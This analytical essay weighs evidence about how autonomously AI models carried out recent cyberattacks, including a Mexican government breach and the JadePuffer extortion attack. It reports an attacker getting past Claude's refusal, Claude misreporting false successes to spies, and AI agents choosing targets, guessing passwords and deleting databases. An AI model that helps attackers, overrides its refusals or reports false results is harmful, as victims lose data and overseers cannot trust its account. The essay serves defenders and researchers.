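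No one outside Anthropic has publicly checked its account. Graham testified under oath, which gave him a strong reason to be accurate, but he was speaking for the company. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) relied on Anthropic's report when it invited the company to testify, and its members then interpreted the same facts differently. The committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in its headline. Three weeks later Josh Brecheen, one of the subcommittee chairmen, said it showed that complex attacks could run "with little to no human interaction". Investigators recovered the attacker's logs in the later breach of Mexican government agencies, which makes this type of attack more plausible but can't confirm the details of this one.

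Daniel Card, another security researcher, dismissed the whole thing as "marketing guff". Anthropic did have something to gain, since it sells Claude to defenders and its report advises them to try AI. Graham also used the hearing to argue for restricting China's access to advanced chips, a policy the company favours. But Anthropic also admitted that spies had used Claude for up to two weeks before the company noticed, and that Claude had misled the spies. A pure advertisement would probably have left out both facts. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to distrust the broadest phrases, such as "largely executed without human intervention", but a weaker reason to think that the company invented the campaign.

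Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted the claim for a different reason. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), he asked why attackers should get such good results from models that frustrated everybody else. Anthropic's explanation is partly that the attackers deceived Claude about the purpose of the work and partly that they put a great deal of effort into their framework. Tentler's doubt looks much weaker a year later. Anthropic now says that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every type of attacker it investigates, helped by free frameworks that anyone can download. In one of its 2026 cases, a criminal took login tokens for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. These cases also come from Anthropic, but they involve many unrelated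 attackers.

Ars Technica asked what use so much automation is if most of the attacks fail. Beaumont added that the attackers weren't inventing anything new, and Graham conceded this to Congress. But an AI can run a familiar attack by itself, so novelty has little to do with autonomy. The success rate matters more. Without knowing how a human team would have done against the same 30 organisations, nobody can tell whether Claude made the spies more successful or only let them fail faster and more cheaply. The hacker with the stolen keys got into at least 14 of 42 targets in 2026, a better rate, but political parties and small media outlets are probably easier to break into than large technology companies.

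The amount of human direction varied in Anthropic's more recent cases. The company writes that people have kept "the decisions that matter most to them", especially choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money. It found that some operations ran for hours or days with very little supervision, and a few scheduled jobs ran with none. But a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins in the September report.

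## The attacker's own logs: the breach of Mexican government agencies

Anthropic holds the records of the espionage campaign, so outsiders have to rely on its account of how much Claude did. The breach of Mexican government agencies is better documented because the attacker kept detailed records and left them exposed on the internet. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, was testing new ways of watching hackers online when its researchers found evidence of recent attacks. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), one batch contained long conversations between an attacker and Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems, along with hundreds of attack scripts and thousands of AI-written reports.

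Gambit published its findings in a blog post on 24 February 2026 and a technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. The report, by Gambit's director of threat intelligence, Eyal Sela, gave most of the exact counts and a set of indicators of compromise.

Gambit Security (2026) announced the research and $61 million of funding in the same press release on 25 February. The company sells software that helps organisations recover from attacks, and it used the breach to argue that trying to block attacks is no longer enough. It wrote that AI "didn't just assist, it functioned as the operational team", and later in the same paragraph that Claude carried out the attack "under the guidance of the attacker". The two statements are compatible, since a team can work under guidance, but the first suggests much less human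 involvement.

### How the person and the two models divided the work

The attacker began preparing in November 2025, according to SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a security company's summary of the technical report. Before accessing any live system, the attacker had organised the project, written instructions and approved certain types of command in advance. The attack ran from 27 December to mid-February, about seven weeks. Gambit said in February that it had lasted roughly a month. Live Science's figure of "two and a half months" is right only if it includes some of the preparation.

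Claude refused at first, but the attacker got past the refusal and was running code on a live server at the SAT, Mexico's federal tax authority, about 40 minutes later. From then on, Claude Code did most of the technical work inside the networks. It adapted exploits to the systems it found, gained wider access, moved between machines and helped copy data out.

A custom program collected information about the servers that the attacker had reached and sent it to a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which analysed it and returned structured reports. SOCRadar counts 2,597 reports on 305 of the tax authority's servers. According to Check Point Research, the attacker then used these findings to set tasks for new Claude sessions. Claude had written all of the collection program, which was more than 17,000 lines long, according to *AI in the Breach*, an analysis of part of the material by the industrial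 security company Dragos.

GPT-4.1 had little autonomy in this arrangement. It repeatedly received data and sent back a report, much as the models inside EvilTokens do. Claude had more autonomy, and Gambit's log of one break-in shows it revising an attack script eight times in seven minutes. A person could have prompted each revision with a few words, but could hardly have written all eight at that speed, and a fixed program wouldn't have revised the script.

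GPT-4.1's reports may still have influenced the attack's direction a good deal. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, told Bloomberg, in a story Claims Journal carried, that the reports specified "exactly which internal targets to attack next". The operator could ignore this advice. But 2,597 reports in seven weeks is more than 50 a day, and it seems unlikely that one person read them all closely while also running the attack, so GPT-4.1 may in effect have chosen some of the targets.

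Claude also had some influence on which organisations the attacker targeted. The attacker wanted government identities and asked Claude which other agencies might hold them. For this reason, Simpson thought some of the break-ins were opportunistic.

### Five commands for every instruction

Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* quotes the technical report's main count. Over 34 sessions, the attacker sent Claude 1,088 instructions, and Claude executed 5,317 computer commands in response.

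| Ratio | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commands per instruction | 5,317 ÷ 1,088 | 4.9 |
| Instructions per session | 1,088 ÷ 34 | 32 |
| Commands per session | 5,317 ÷ 34 | 156 |
| Instructions per agency, if there were nine | 1,088 ÷ 9 | 121 |

On average, Claude took about five steps between the attacker's instructions. The attacker intervened far more often than the invented thief with the garden centres, who answered three questions in 1,500 steps. The attacker gave an average of 32 instructions per session, so they plainly didn't leave Claude to work alone.

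The phrase "minimal human direction between steps" in Check Point's press release fairly describes those runs of about five commands. Without "between steps", it is hard to defend, because the attacker gave 1,088 instructions over seven weeks, or about 22 a day.

The same figure looks smaller when converted into working time. If the attacker spent two minutes on each instruction, including reading the result of the last one, the total would be about 36 hours, less than an ordinary working week, for an attack on at least nine organisations. Two minutes is a guess, and the total leaves out preparation and everything the attacker did by hand. But a person can intervene often and still do far less work than the attack would once have needed.

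These ratios count every message equally, so they don't show how much each instruction mattered. Some of the attacker's messages asked Claude to explain unfamiliar systems, and others made requests that Claude declined. At the other extreme, the attacker told Claude to survey the whole internal network of a water utility.

An average of 4.9 commands per instruction could also come from a mix of two very different ways of working. If 1,000 of the instructions had led to one command each and the other 88 to 49 each, the total would be 5,312 commands, almost exactly the real figure. The attacker would have been supervising Claude step by step in more than nine messages out of ten, yet four-fifths of the commands would have come from the 88 instructions after which Claude was left to work on its own. The published totals fit this pattern as well as they fit a steady five commands per instruction.

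Commands vary just as much in how much work they do. One might list the files in a folder, while another might start a program that tries a long list of passwords. A count of commands therefore understates how much work was done without a person, and it probably leaves out GPT-4.1's reports.

Gambit's count of 121 instructions per agency includes every message, while Anthropic's estimate of four to six decision points per target for GTG-1002 includes only critical decisions. The two figures therefore don't show that the Mexican attacker was at least 20 times as involved. A fair comparison would require someone to sort the 1,088 instructions into goals, choices, corrections, approvals and questions, which is possible because Gambit recovered them individually.

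### AI's share of the remote commands

Gambit also found that AI accounted for about 75% of remote command execution, meaning commands run on the victims' computers from a distance. Summaries of the finding differ on what the AI did. Hackread writes that Claude Code "ran" the commands, and SOCRadar writes that it "generated" them. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* attributes them to "AI-assisted workflows", which could include commands that Claude wrote and the attacker pasted in. None of the three describes who decided that the commands were worth running.

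If the 5,317 commands are the 75%, the total would be about 7,100, and about 1,800 would have come from the attacker or from ordinary software. This estimate is rough because the two figures may count different things.

Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports, citing Gambit, that the attacker compromised several of the nine victim organisations with manual hacking methods. The common summary, that AI broke into nine government agencies, is therefore wrong. The overall 75% may combine some victims where Claude did nearly everything with others where it did little. Claude filled gaps in the attacker's knowledge, but the manual compromises mean that the attacker also had real skill.

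### What other investigators found

Gambit asked Dragos to examine one of the break-ins, at the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. Dragos studied more than 350 files, mostly AI-written attack scripts, and found the clearest example of Claude acting without being told to.

The attacker had got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to explore it. Claude noticed a server that linked the network to the equipment that monitors and controls the water system. Nobody had told it to look for industrial equipment, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker knew much about such systems. Claude judged the server a valuable target, researched the product and launched an automated attempt to guess its password. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever reached the control systems.

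The person had chosen the network and the general task, but Claude chose which machine to target. Identifying the most important server takes skill in a conventional attack, so Claude was directing part of this one in a meaningful sense. However, this was a single episode, and it was unsuccessful. Dragos, which might have been expected to emphasize the danger to its customers, writes that current models give attackers no new abilities against industrial systems and that some public discussion has amplified "fear and hype".

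Dragos worked from files that Gambit had given it, so its analysis offers a second interpretation of the logs but little evidence of whether they are genuine. The best check on that is Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking*, a study of an attacker that the security company had been tracking as SHADOW-AETHER-040. Trend Micro's researchers found a server that the attacker used to control the operation, and it exposed conversations with an AI agent. They noticed that the details matched news reports of the Mexican breach, then used the indicators of compromise in the fuller account to confirm that it was the same attacker. It isn't clear whether they and Gambit found the same server. Even if they did, the two companies examined the evidence separately, and Trend Micro also saw the attacker targeting private companies in finance, aviation and retail.

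The conversations that Trend Micro read cover the compromise of six Mexican government bodies in nine days, from 27 December to 4 January. That is fast for what may have been one person. But Trend Micro describes how the attacker worked with the agent much less dramatically than Gambit does. It found that the attacker "didn't fully delegate operations" and used the agent mainly as an assistant, interrupting and correcting it whenever it went in an unwanted direction.

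This is better evidence of how much a human directed the attack than any ratio, because it comes from people who read the instructions. It is consistent with an average of five commands per instruction, but hard to reconcile with Check Point's statement that the AI "ran the operation". However, those nine days came at the start, when a careful person would watch a new tool most closely, and the attacker may have given Claude more freedom later. Claude seems to have had a good deal of freedom in the Monterrey episode, which dates from January.

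Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has described a campaign against a Mexican transport organisation, federal ministries, and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. Its research cites Gambit's report but doesn't independently document the breach that Gambit investigated, which ran from December to February. The intrusion that Unit 42 observed took place in April 2026, and the earliest piece of the attacker's infrastructure that it dates is from 27 February, after the earlier breach had ended. Its evidence of AI is also less direct than Gambit's. The researchers saw repeated trial and error in the attacker's scripts and found a chat interface for AI models on one of the attacker's servers. Unit 42 may have found the same person at work again, or somebody with similar habits.

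### How large the breach was

Gambit's February press release lists the victims as nine Mexican government institutions near the top, but as ten government bodies and a financial institution further down. Early coverage, such as *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (Paganini, 2026), used the larger count. Accounts based on the April report generally give nine, and SOCRadar names them: the tax authority, the national electoral institute, the state governments of Mexico, Jalisco, Michoacán and Tamaulipas, Mexico City's civil registry and health department, and the Monterrey utility. The count of nine is safer to use because each victim is named.

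The damage varied among the nine organizations. At the tax authority, the attacker took records in bulk and built a service that forged tax certificates from live government data. SOCRadar lists only a compromised email server at the health department. At the Monterrey utility, the attacker took a few thousand procurement records but got little further, because the utility had kept its systems up to date and managed its passwords better.

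Gambit describes the attacker as an individual, while Live Science writes of "a small group of individuals" and Trend Micro leaves both possibilities open. The number of attackers matters for the claim that AI let one person do the work of a team. The logs record what was typed, so two people taking turns at the same keyboard could easily look like one. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, and Gambit doesn't believe a foreign government was involved.

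The best-known figure, 195 million, refers to taxpayer records. Gambit's press release calls them "identities", but Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the records must include companies, people who have died, or duplicates. SOCRadar adds about 220 million records from Mexico City's civil registry, where births, deaths and marriages are separate entries, so one person may appear many times. The two sets total roughly 415 million, which is the source of the "400 million" in some accounts. Live Science quotes the report as listing "295 civil records". The word "million" is presumably missing, but 295 million would still not match SOCRadar's number.

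Some writers also blur the difference between records the attacker could reach and records the attacker took. SOCRadar reports that the attacker copied about 13,800 voter card records from the electoral institute and probably had access to tens of millions. In February, Gambit put the total stolen at around 150 gigabytes. Divided among 195 million tax records alone, that is less than 800 bytes each, enough for a few lines of a database but not for a full tax file.

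### What the agencies said

The agencies have confirmed almost none of this. The electoral institute told Bloomberg it hadn't identified any breach or unauthorised access in recent months. Jalisco's state government denied that the attacker had got into its systems and said only federal networks were affected. The national digital agency said cybersecurity was a priority but didn't comment on the breaches. The tax authority, the other three state governments, the civil registry and the Monterrey utility didn't immediately respond to Bloomberg. SC Media reports that the tax authority also dismissed the reported breach, so it may have replied later.

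These denials carry different weight. The electoral institute said only that it had found nothing, which an organisation that had missed an intrusion would also say. Jalisco directly contradicted the claim that it was breached, but SOCRadar's summary lists 50,000 patient records, 17,000 records about victims of domestic violence and control of 37 database servers, among other items. It is hard to see where such specific figures came from if the attacker never got in. Still, they come from the attacker's side, and Claude had reported false successes to the spies a few months earlier, so the files themselves would be stronger evidence than an AI's account of stealing them.

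A general official statement about stolen Mexican government data from this period could refer to any of several incidents. In late January 2026, while the AI-assisted attack was under way, a group called Chronus leaked 2.3 terabytes of data from Mexican institutions, including the tax authority. TV Azteca's *Ciberataque filtró datos de instituciones federales, estatales y partidistas en México* (2026) puts the number of people affected at more than 36 million. The Chronus leak was about 15 times as large as the AI-assisted theft, and nothing published about either case connects the two. Mexican officials had also said in December that they were investigating breaches at several public institutions, without naming an attacker.

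### What Anthropic and OpenAI said

Both AI companies confirmed that the attacker had used, or tried to use, their models. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it had investigated Gambit's findings, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. It also said that Claude had occasionally refused requests even after the attack was under way, and that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, contained probes that could disrupt this kind of misuse. Because Anthropic has its own record of the conversations, its response is good evidence that the logs are real, but weaker evidence about the stolen data.

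Anthropic seems to have acted because Gambit came forward. In the espionage campaign, it had caught the attackers itself within two weeks. Here, the attacker worked with Claude for about seven weeks, and Anthropic didn't say in its statement that it had noticed anything before Gambit did. If one attacker could do this much for that long, Anthropic's own reports probably don't include every case of misuse, even of Claude.

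OpenAI also banned the attacker's accounts. But it said its models had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports GPT-4.1 produced. OpenAI may have meant different requests. According to Claims Journal, the attacker also asked ChatGPT directly for advice on moving through the networks and avoiding detection, and a model might well refuse that but agree to summarise a server's settings. OpenAI made its statement in February, more than six weeks before Gambit published the count of reports.

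## Other attack servers that researchers recovered

Like the attacker in Mexico, other attackers have carelessly left servers open. Researchers have learned about three other operations from attackers' own files: Bissa Scanner, the FortiGate campaign and exploit_agent. Check Point Research included Bissa Scanner and the FortiGate campaign in its July report, and Google announced exploit_agent four months later. Exploit_agent is the most relevant to Check Point's claim because Google says it could find a flaw and attack through it without human approval.

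### Bissa Scanner

The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a server that an attacker used to break into many victims' systems and to store and check the stolen data. Zach Stanford, a security researcher at Microsoft, and Renzon Cruz of Unit 42 wrote the report, according to iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op*. They found more than 13,000 files on the server.

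The operation scanned millions of systems for one publicly known flaw and recorded more than 900 successful exploits. If "millions" means at least two million, at most about one scan in 2,000 succeeded. That rate is good enough for an automated attack because a failed scan uses almost no resources.

Bissa Scanner's automated pipeline tried the exploit, scored the results, alerted the operator and collected passwords and access keys. The operator used Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to support the exploitation and help organise the work. This fits Check Point Research's description of the AI as "one step back from exploitation". A pipeline can repeat the same break-in 900 times without a model choosing anything, so the scale of Bissa Scanner is weak evidence that AI can direct an intrusion, and better evidence that AI helps someone run a large criminal operation.

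The operator took whatever access the scans turned up. The DFIR Report found that the operator then sorted through the access, checked the stolen data and concentrated on part of it. Check Point Research says AI helped pick out the valuable access. Both accounts could be right, because the operator could have asked a model to rank the victims and then decided which ones to pursue. The sorted results alone don't show whether the operator's judgement or the model's mattered more.

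The number of victims is also uncertain from the files, because the figure of 900 counts successful exploits and one organisation may account for several. iTnews reports that the attacker's online storage also held more than 30,000 differently named configuration files from 10 to 21 April alone. Files of this type often contain passwords. There were about 33 of them for every confirmed exploit, so the 30,000 figure should not be treated as a count of victims.

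### The FortiGate campaign

The Hacker News (2026) reports that Amazon's threat intelligence team saw a Russian-speaking criminal compromise more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. These devices control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. This is almost certainly the campaign that Check Point Research describes using an independent researcher's findings, because the dates, devices and methods match.

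The attacker got in through management pages that the devices' owners had left open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second login check, and did not exploit any software flaw. CJ Moses, the head of security for Amazon Integrated Security, called these weaknesses "fundamental security gaps that AI helped an unsophisticated actor exploit at scale".

The attacker compromised 600 devices in 39 days, or about 15 a day, which an ordinary password-guessing script could manage. According to TechCentral.ie's *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries* (2026), Amazon's researchers found that the attacker used AI to plan, manage and conduct the attacks. Inside some networks, the attacker broke into the system that manages staff accounts, stole password databases and tried to infect backups. Check Point Research reports that the attacker used two AI models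 at several stages.

That work normally takes some skill, and Amazon judged that this attacker had little. If Amazon is right, the campaign supports Finkelstein's claim that the "expertise barrier" is falling better than the expert-built VoidLink does.

This also makes it harder to tell who directed the attack. A novice can approve every step of a model's plan without being able to tell whether it is good, so the FortiGate attacker may have formally directed the campaign while relying on the models for most of the judgement. To find out, researchers would need to know how often the attacker rejected or changed the models' advice.

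The files also can't show how well the attacker would have done without AI. The 600 figure is the number of devices, not organisations, and an attacker who gets past a firewall may not get much further into the network.

### exploit_agent: from a software update to an attack

Google Threat Intelligence Group reports quarterly on how attackers use AI. Its latest report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 16 November, describes exploit_agent, which Google's researchers found on an exposed server along with data stolen from victims. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, quotes Google as writing that attackers had automated the finding and exploiting of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time", meaning that the system did not have to wait for a person's decision.

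When a software maker fixes a flaw, anyone who compares the old code with the new may be able to work out what was wrong. The exploit_agent system makes this comparison continuously for popular web software. When a fix appears, it uses AI models to infer the flaw and draft an exploit, then launches the exploit at computers whose owners haven't installed the update.

A script could watch for updates and launch the attacks. The models worked out what a change meant and wrote code to exploit it, which used to require an expert. The builder decided in advance that the system would compare, infer, write and attack, in that order, though the AI had real choices to make within those steps.

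"Vulnerability discovery" also slightly overstates what exploit_agent does. It rediscovers n-days, which are flaws that the software's maker has already found and published fixes for. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google thinks attackers may find this more efficient than using models to hunt for zero-days, because an update gives the model a limited amount of code to study.

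Otto writes that AI ran the attack "end-to-end", with no human involved "at any stage of the intrusion". That goes further than the Google sentence he quotes, which covers only the steps from finding a flaw to using it. Those steps do little more than get an attacker in. The server also held scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are hidden pages that let an attacker control a web server. One script removed rival attackers' webshells. The scripts show that the operator was ready for the later stages of an intrusion, but a person could have run them.

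### Whether exploit_agent broke in

Google says that the system successfully attacked organisations, but Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, notes that the company didn't disclose how many.

The stolen data shows that somebody had got into victims' systems, but not necessarily by using exploit_agent, because the operator also had password-guessing scripts on the same server. To link a theft to exploit_agent, an investigator would have to match that victim's data to an exploit that the tool had written and launched.

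Kelli Vanderlee, one of the report's four authors, gives Google's clearest statement in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026). She calls the case the first example Google has identified of an attacker using models to automate the whole sequence "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". The natural reading is that at least some of the attacks worked, although "to gain" could describe the purpose rather than the result. In the same article, Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, more cautiously described a system set up to reach "an attempted break-in" without a person steering each step.

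The difference between an attempted attack and a break-in matters here because some of the AI-written exploits failed. Such failures can be common. Otto reports that after the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. A system that launches every exploit it writes will carry out many fully autonomous attacks that fail.

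It is therefore reasonable to believe that exploit_agent broke into some systems without a person approving the attack, but Google has given no basis for estimating the number of victims.

### What people still did

Somebody had to build exploit_agent or get a copy, install it, rent or steal a server, and connect it to AI models. The system used both frontier models, which are the most advanced, and local models running on the operator's own machines. The use of local models suggests that this operator got more use out of them than the criminals on the forums that Check Point Research monitors, though perhaps only for easier jobs.

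Riley reports that a settings file contains a comment in Russian with an instruction to enter the access keys for the models "right here, not in the chat". So the system depended on a person for access to its AI. The wording sounds rather like an AI coding assistant advising the person it was writing the software for. That's only a guess, but if it's correct, AI also helped with the setup.

Access to good models is expensive, and some attackers steal it. Matthews reports that Google found criminals breaking into companies' cloud accounts to run AI systems, which cost some victims more than $100,000 in a day. Google hasn't said how exploit_agent's operator paid for its models.

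The Russian comments are also the main evidence of who was responsible. Google didn't name a group or a country, and Information Age reports only that a Russian speaker may have developed the system, operated it or both. The developer and operator could be different people, since criminals often sell and share tools. The comments aren't enough to connect exploit_agent with the FortiGate attacker, who also spoke Russian.

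A human probably chose the targets too. The victim data suggested a focus on French websites in media, entertainment and education. Outdated systems exist everywhere, so a program attacking whatever it found should have hit a wider mix of countries. The simplest explanation is that the operator gave it a list or told it where to look. But the sites may have had some software in common, and the data left on one server may not be typical of everything the operator attacked.

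| Part of the attack | People | exploit_agent |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Installed the system, supplied the models and probably chose whom to attack | May have had AI-written code |
| Direction | Fixed the order of the steps in advance | Decided which code changes revealed a flaw and how to exploit it |
| Execution | Possibly the later stages | Launched the exploits |

This operator seems to have had very little to do once the system was running, compared with the attacker in Mexico. The phrase "minimal human direction" describes exploit_agent better than it does any of the live cases in Check Point's July report.

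### Noisy attacks and Google's "first"

Autonomous systems like exploit_agent favour speed over stealth, trying many ways in where a careful human attacker would try one. Riley writes that running them without restrictions leaves a "noisy" trail that helps defenders detect them.

Some of that noise may come from the operators' choices rather than a limit of the AI. Someone attacking thousands of websites for quick gains has little reason to be quiet, unlike a spy who wants to stay in one network for a year. Google expects the tools to become harder to detect as they improve. Quieter systems may already exist, and researchers would be less likely to have found them.

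"First" can only mean the first that Google has identified. Anthropic had already reported in September that a few attackers' scheduled jobs ran with no supervision, although it didn't describe them as going all the way from a software update to a break-in. The main case in Google's September edition was a theft of passwords that AI agents planned and carried out in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. Google also said in that edition that it had seen no fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets, which makes its November claim more believable.

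Google, which sells both AI and protection against attackers, made a claim similar to Check Point's in its accompanying statement: "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived." John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, was more measured. He said attackers are "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale".

Even in Google's own report, exploit_agent is unusual, as other cases involve much less autonomy. An intruder in the US aerospace sector used CAIRN, an open-source framework that coordinates several AI agents. Between late August and early October, another attacker used a modified version of PentAGI, a similar tool, to look for weaknesses at organisations across Asia. Riley says such frameworks automate separate steps of live intrusions.

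### The zero-day that people planned to use

Vanderlee called exploit_agent a significant escalation from a case that Google had published six months earlier. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 11 May described a criminal group that had an exploit for a zero-day in an open-source system administration tool. The exploit let an attacker get past the tool's second login check. Verdict reports that Google had "high confidence" that the criminals had used an AI model to develop the exploit.

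Google worked with the software's maker to report the flaw properly, and The Next Web writes that the discovery prevented a planned mass attack. Google doesn't think the criminals used its own model, Gemini.

| | The May case | exploit_agent |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | Unknown to the software's maker | Already fixed by the maker |
| AI's part | Helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, in Google's judgement | Worked out the flaw, wrote the exploit and launched it |
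| People's part | Planned a mass attack | Built and supplied the system |
| Main evidence of AI's part | The style of the code | The system itself |
| Known result | Google intervened before the mass attack | Some break-ins, number undisclosed |

The AI had a harder technical problem in May, when there was no published fix to study, than in November, when it had more freedom. The two cases therefore don't show a single ability growing over six months. An attacker could have connected a model to a launching program well before November, and the decision to let it attack without asking depends partly on how much risk the operator will accept.

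The evidence from May is also less direct. Google's researchers recognised patterns in the exploit's code that are typical of language models, which is good reason to think a model wrote it. But a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the exploit. The Next Web describes the flaw as a mistake in the program's logic that traditional scanning tools would have accepted as working code, so either a model that reads code for its meaning or an experienced person could plausibly have found it. One exploit is too little evidence for the article's further conclusion that criminals now use AI to find such flaws "at scale".

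### More servers, with mixed results

Researchers reported on at least three more servers in the autumn of 2026. In October the security firm VULONE described a China-linked operator who ran 66 AI-driven operations against governments and companies across Asia in 16 days. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* reports that the operations reached 48 systems. About four operations a day would be a lot for one person working by hand, though the count depends on what VULONE treats as a separate operation.

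Cisco Talos examined 6,360 files from a group it calls UAT-10147 and found strong signs of AI help in more than 200 of them. The group's logs covered scans of more than 650,000 systems. AI let the operator try attacks on many more kinds of software, but ThreatRoundup's *UAT-10147’s Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success* reports that the confirmed break-ins came from old flaws that already had fixes. Against one widely used program, the attackers succeeded on 24 of 13,028 machines.

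SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) reports that an AI agent took over 1,093 servers running Metabase, a data analysis program, in four weeks, and that the attacker also breached public bodies. That is about 39 servers a day, more than twice the rate of the FortiGate campaign. BabidiGhost was also far more successful than UAT-10147. Both used AI, so the difference probably has more to do with how many system owners had left an exploitable weakness unfixed than with how independently the AI worked.

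## Traces left on the systems that were attacked

Attackers rarely leave a server open for researchers to find, so investigators usually have only the traces on the victim's machines and must infer from the intruder's behaviour whether an AI agent was acting. Sysdig, a cloud security company, has published an unusually detailed attempt to do this.

### The JadePuffer attack

Michael Clark, who runs threat research at Sysdig, describes in *JADEPUFFER* (2026) an extortion attack "driven end-to-end by a large language model". He believes it is the first documented case of its kind. The attack took place in late June 2026 and involved two servers. JadePuffer is Sysdig's name for the attacker.

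The first server ran Langflow, a free program for building AI applications. The intruder got in through a flaw that had been public for about a year. It searched the server for passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets, explored the other services it could reach, and set the server to contact the attacker every half-hour. It then used this server to get into the second one, which held databases and the settings for an organisation's software. There it created an administrator account, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. Afterwards it deleted whole databases.

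Clark counted more than 600 payloads, pieces of code that an attacker sends to run on someone else's machine. Crystal Morin, a strategist at Sysdig, said in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) that the attack on the database took about 30 minutes. Neither Morin nor Clark thought any single technique was new.

News sites put the claim more strongly than Clark had. *Experts warn of the first documented case of 'agentic ransomware'* (Cawley, 2026) described an attack "run entirely by an LLM", and *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) said there was "no human directing it".

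### How Sysdig recognised an AI

The best-known evidence comes from a mistake the intruder made on the second server. It created an administrator account, tried to log in and failed. Twelve seconds later it was testing two possible explanations at once. Nineteen seconds after that, it sent 15 lines of new code that deleted the faulty account and made another by a different method. The next login, 11 seconds later, worked. Clark's figure of 31 seconds covers the time from the failed login to the new code.

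A person could hardly have read the error, found the cause and written that code in 31 seconds. But a skilled attacker with several versions ready could have sent the next one in that time, and a script could have done it in one second. The correction fitted the failure closely, which counts against both explanations. Clark found the same pattern elsewhere in the attack. When a service replied in an unexpected format, the next payload read that format. When links between databases blocked a deletion, the next payload dealt with the links. A script's author would have had to foresee each of these problems.

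The payloads were also full of plain-language explanations, including a note on which databases were most worth deleting. Models add such notes by default, while people seldom annotate code they will use only once. Google relied on the same kind of clue in its May zero-day case.

Sysdig's most direct test was a trap. Clark explained on the podcast that his team hides the location of a file or service inside ordinary paragraphs, sometimes in a rare language. The location isn't written in a form a script could search for, so only something that understands the paragraph can find it. JadePuffer's agent read the text and acted on it in sessions weeks apart.

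| Trace | What it makes unlikely | What could still produce it |
|---|---|---|
| A correction within seconds | A person writing the new code | A script with prepared alternatives |
| Explanations in the code | A person writing the code unaided | A person running code that a model wrote earlier |
| Fixes that fit several different surprises | A fixed script | A skilled person, given more time |
| Following directions hidden in prose | A fixed script | A person who read the text |

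Together, the traces strongly support Clark's conclusion that a model was doing the work, though no single trace is enough. The trap almost rules out a script, and the speed almost rules out a person working without a model.

The traces are much weaker evidence that the model was working alone. In the Mexican breach, Claude's rapid revisions of an attack script would have left much the same traces, even though the attacker was instructing it regularly. A person watching an agent can type "try again" in a second or two, and that message never reaches the victim's machine.

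Timing over a longer period would help to distinguish an agent that waits for a person's approval from one left alone. The first should pause before the most important steps, and for longer when the person is away or asleep. The second should move from searching a server to destroying a database about as quickly as it moves between small steps. Clark gives exact times for the failed login but not for the whole attack, so outsiders can't look for such pauses.

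### A decoy and what was probably a real victim

Security companies often put deliberately vulnerable machines, called honeypots, on the internet to watch what attackers do. The Langflow server was almost certainly one, although Clark doesn't call it that. His team had planted text on it, and he writes that a stolen file landed "inside the jail", which sounds like an enclosure built to hold an intruder. The attacker also got into the same server through the same flaw in July, after Sysdig had published its findings. A business that knew about the first break-in would surely have fixed the flaw. According to VPNCentral's *Critical Langflow flaw was exploited within 20 hours*, Sysdig had already used honeypots to observe attacks on another Langflow flaw.

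The second server seems to have been real. Clark describes it as a victim's production server, meaning one in everyday use, and on the podcast he said it belonged to a third party. Its database names suggest a service with customers, invitations and points. So many linked databases would be unusually elaborate bait, though the server could still have been another company's honeypot, since its administrator account was open to the internet and its owner had neglected basic protections. Most likely, JadePuffer broke into a decoy and used it to attack a real organisation, which Sysdig hasn't named.

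The agent searched for passwords on a machine that Sysdig had prepared for intruders, so its success there is poor evidence of how it would do in a real company's network. The destruction happened on a real victim's server, but Sysdig appears to have seen it only through the payloads it captured on the Langflow server. Even the figure of 1,342 records matches a count in the agent's own ransom note. Brandefense, another security company, points out that no government agency or independent authority has confirmed the incident.

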